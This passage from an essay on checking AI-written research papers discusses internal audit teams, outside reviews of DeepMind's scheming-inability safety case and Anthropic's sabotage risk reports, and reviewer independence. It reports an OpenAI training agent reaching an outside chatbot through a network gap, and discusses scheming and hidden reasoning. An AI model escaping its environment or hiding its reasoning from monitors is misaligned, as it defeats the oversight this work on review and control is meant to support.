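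A lab also needs to know which fields its staff are competent to judge. It could give an employee ten pairs of papers from one field, each pairing a sound paper with one that has a known fatal error, and ask which paper has the error. Someone who guesses will get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. An employee who gets five or six right should not approve papers in that field.

### An audit team that reports to the board

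A research team that wants to publish has a reason to accept weak checks. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed a remedy that many listed companies already use, an internal audit team that reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The auditors tell the board how far it can trust that information.

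Schuett proposes this division of labour for managing the risks of powerful models, but it also suits research papers. The research team is responsible for its own work, reviewers advise and challenge the team, and auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors could run planted-error tests without warning and ask employees to show the evidence behind claims they signed. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An employee whose manager had overruled a serious objection could take the objection to the auditors.

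Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and delay decisions, that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. To deal with these problems, Schuett recommends also using outside reviewers, training auditors in AI, and training AI governance experts in auditing.

On the public information available to Schuett, no leading AI developer seemed to have such an audit team, and none appears to have announced one since. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a different kind of group, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders who recommend safeguards. Management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. An audit team would give that committee a source of information outside management.

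### Outside reviews of safety cases and risk reports

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) tested what outsiders can find in a lab's argument that its model is safe. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection and have a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini did not meet both conditions.

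Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read it separately and wrote down their concerns, so that one person's view was less likely to sway the rest. They then checked the definitions, worked out ways the model could do harm, looked for weaknesses in every step and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three opposing arguments. Throughout, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' tendency to look for support.

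They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required anyone to hide what they were doing. Barrett and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage alone contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it.

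Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. This is a problem of faithfulness, because DeepMind's conclusion covered more than its tests measured.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its case and for making the argument unusually explicit. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had relied on the case when deciding to release Gemini or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. With closer contact, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing definitions and analyses instead of spending time reconstructing them.

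OpenAI started to build such arguments into its procedures in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documents before a lab continues any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI now requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

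A reviewer who finds a problem also needs a way to stop the work quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The equivalent for research papers is to let any reviewer put a paper on hold immediately and discuss afterwards how serious the fault is.

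OpenAI applies its stages to models and does not appear to have set similar ones for the papers those models write. A lab could easily adapt the idea by requiring one review before its staff build on a result and another before publication.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that outside criticism can improve a document before publication. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by two named employees and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR read unredacted drafts, requested internal evidence and interviewed staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions on which its review depended, so it had to trust some of the company's answers.

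An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. At least 11 of the original 23 were gone, many because Anthropic had changed its report. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that it could detect hidden reasoning in its model, but agreed that the overall risk was low.

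A correction to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came too late for its first readers. The report stated that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An employee with access to both versions could have spotted the difference in minutes.

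METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November, more than two months after the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Delay, secrecy, scarce experts and dependent reviewers

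Outside review takes time. The unit-distance announcement came about two weeks after the model's result, and the review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. Schuett argues that haste is expensive too. He cites Google's parent company, Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, though that example doesn't show that longer reviews usually pay for themselves. A lab that fears losing credit for a research paper can post an encrypted copy on the day the model finishes, as First Proof's organisers did with their own proofs, and release the text after the review.

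Secrecy is a weaker objection for papers than for risk reports, because the lab intends to publish the paper anyway. The sensitive material is mostly in the logs, prompts and details of the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a lab say when it is withholding evidence, explain what part that evidence plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible.

This arrangement protects the secrets, but the public has to trust the reviewer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. The report lists the important kinds of evidence that METR could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish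 accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A lab can pay specialists to check its research, but the number of specialists won't grow quickly. The lab can make better use of those it finds by asking them to judge something smaller than a whole paper, such as one lemma or one formal definition. If nobody suitable is available, the lab can delay publication until someone is.

The hardest objection to answer is that some reviewers need the approval of the people they review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that the company can take away. Some METR staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for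 good relations with companies affected the pilot's design, including an option for companies to drop out silently.

METR does disclose these ties, and in its November reviews it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. It says donations fund its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The terms of its reviews have varied. Anthropic had the right to block *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions.

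Both companies are now giving evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with METR and three other organisations, with rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These measures make the reviewers better informed and somewhat more independent, but a company can still withdraw access it gave voluntarily, as Gyges objects. Schuett expects that regulation will eventually be necessary, both for this reason and because developers should not assess their own work.

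A reviewer inside a lab depends on the authors' approval if both report to the same manager. The lab can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the research team choose the reviewer and by letting reviewers publish a dissent alongside the paper.

### Dividing 200 hours among 50 papers

Suppose a lab has 50 papers written by its model and 200 hours of expert time to check them. An AI reviewer from another developer has read them all, and the lab has corrected the faults the reviewer found. Fifteen papers have a Lean proof of the main result. Assume a tenth of those still have a serious fault, such as a misstated theorem or a known result presented as new, and a fifth of the other 35 have one. That makes 8.5 faulty papers on average.

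The lab could spend four hours on each paper and publish all 50. If a four-hour check catches half of the faults, about 4.3 of the published papers will still be faulty.

Alternatively, the experts could spend half an hour on each paper deciding how to handle it. They would ask how much damage an error in the paper would do, which other papers depend on it, and whether anyone available is competent to judge it. The detection rates below are assumptions, which a real lab would replace with the results of its own planted-error tests.

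| Group | Papers | Hours each | Total hours | Faulty papers | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | | | |
| Lean proof: read the statement and search the literature | 15 | 3 | 45 | 1.5 | 80% | 0.3 |
| Important papers in fields the experts know: check deeply | 10 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Routine experiments with complete logs: check lightly | 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |
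| Second independent review of one important paper | 1 | 10 | 10 | | | |
| Do not publish yet | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | | 0 |
| **Total** | **50** | | **200** | **8.5** | | **1.9** |

The lab publishes 35 papers, and about 5% of them are faulty. The rate would have been 8.5% if the lab had treated every paper alike. The second review helps the lab estimate how many errors its experts miss in a deep check.

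The deep checks catch about one faulty paper for every 63 hours of work, while the light checks catch one for every 25. The deep checks are still worthwhile if errors in those ten papers would do much more damage than errors in the others, for example because other papers rely on their results or because the lab will use those results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The ten lightly checked papers account for 1.2 of the 1.9 escaped errors. If the lab also held those back, it would publish 25 papers with about 0.7 escaped errors, or 3%, and have 20 hours left for two more deep checks. Publishing the ten with a clear label may still be reasonable if they report small experiments that other researchers can easily repeat.

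The 15 unpublished papers are those that no available expert can judge, or that depend on results nobody has checked. About 12 of them are probably sound, so holding them back deprives the field of good work. The lab could announce which problems it believes the model has solved while it looks for specialists. But if the model writes another 50 papers next month and the experts still have 200 hours, about 15 more will be held back. To stop the backlog from growing, the lab has to find more experts, make its checks faster or have the model write fewer papers.
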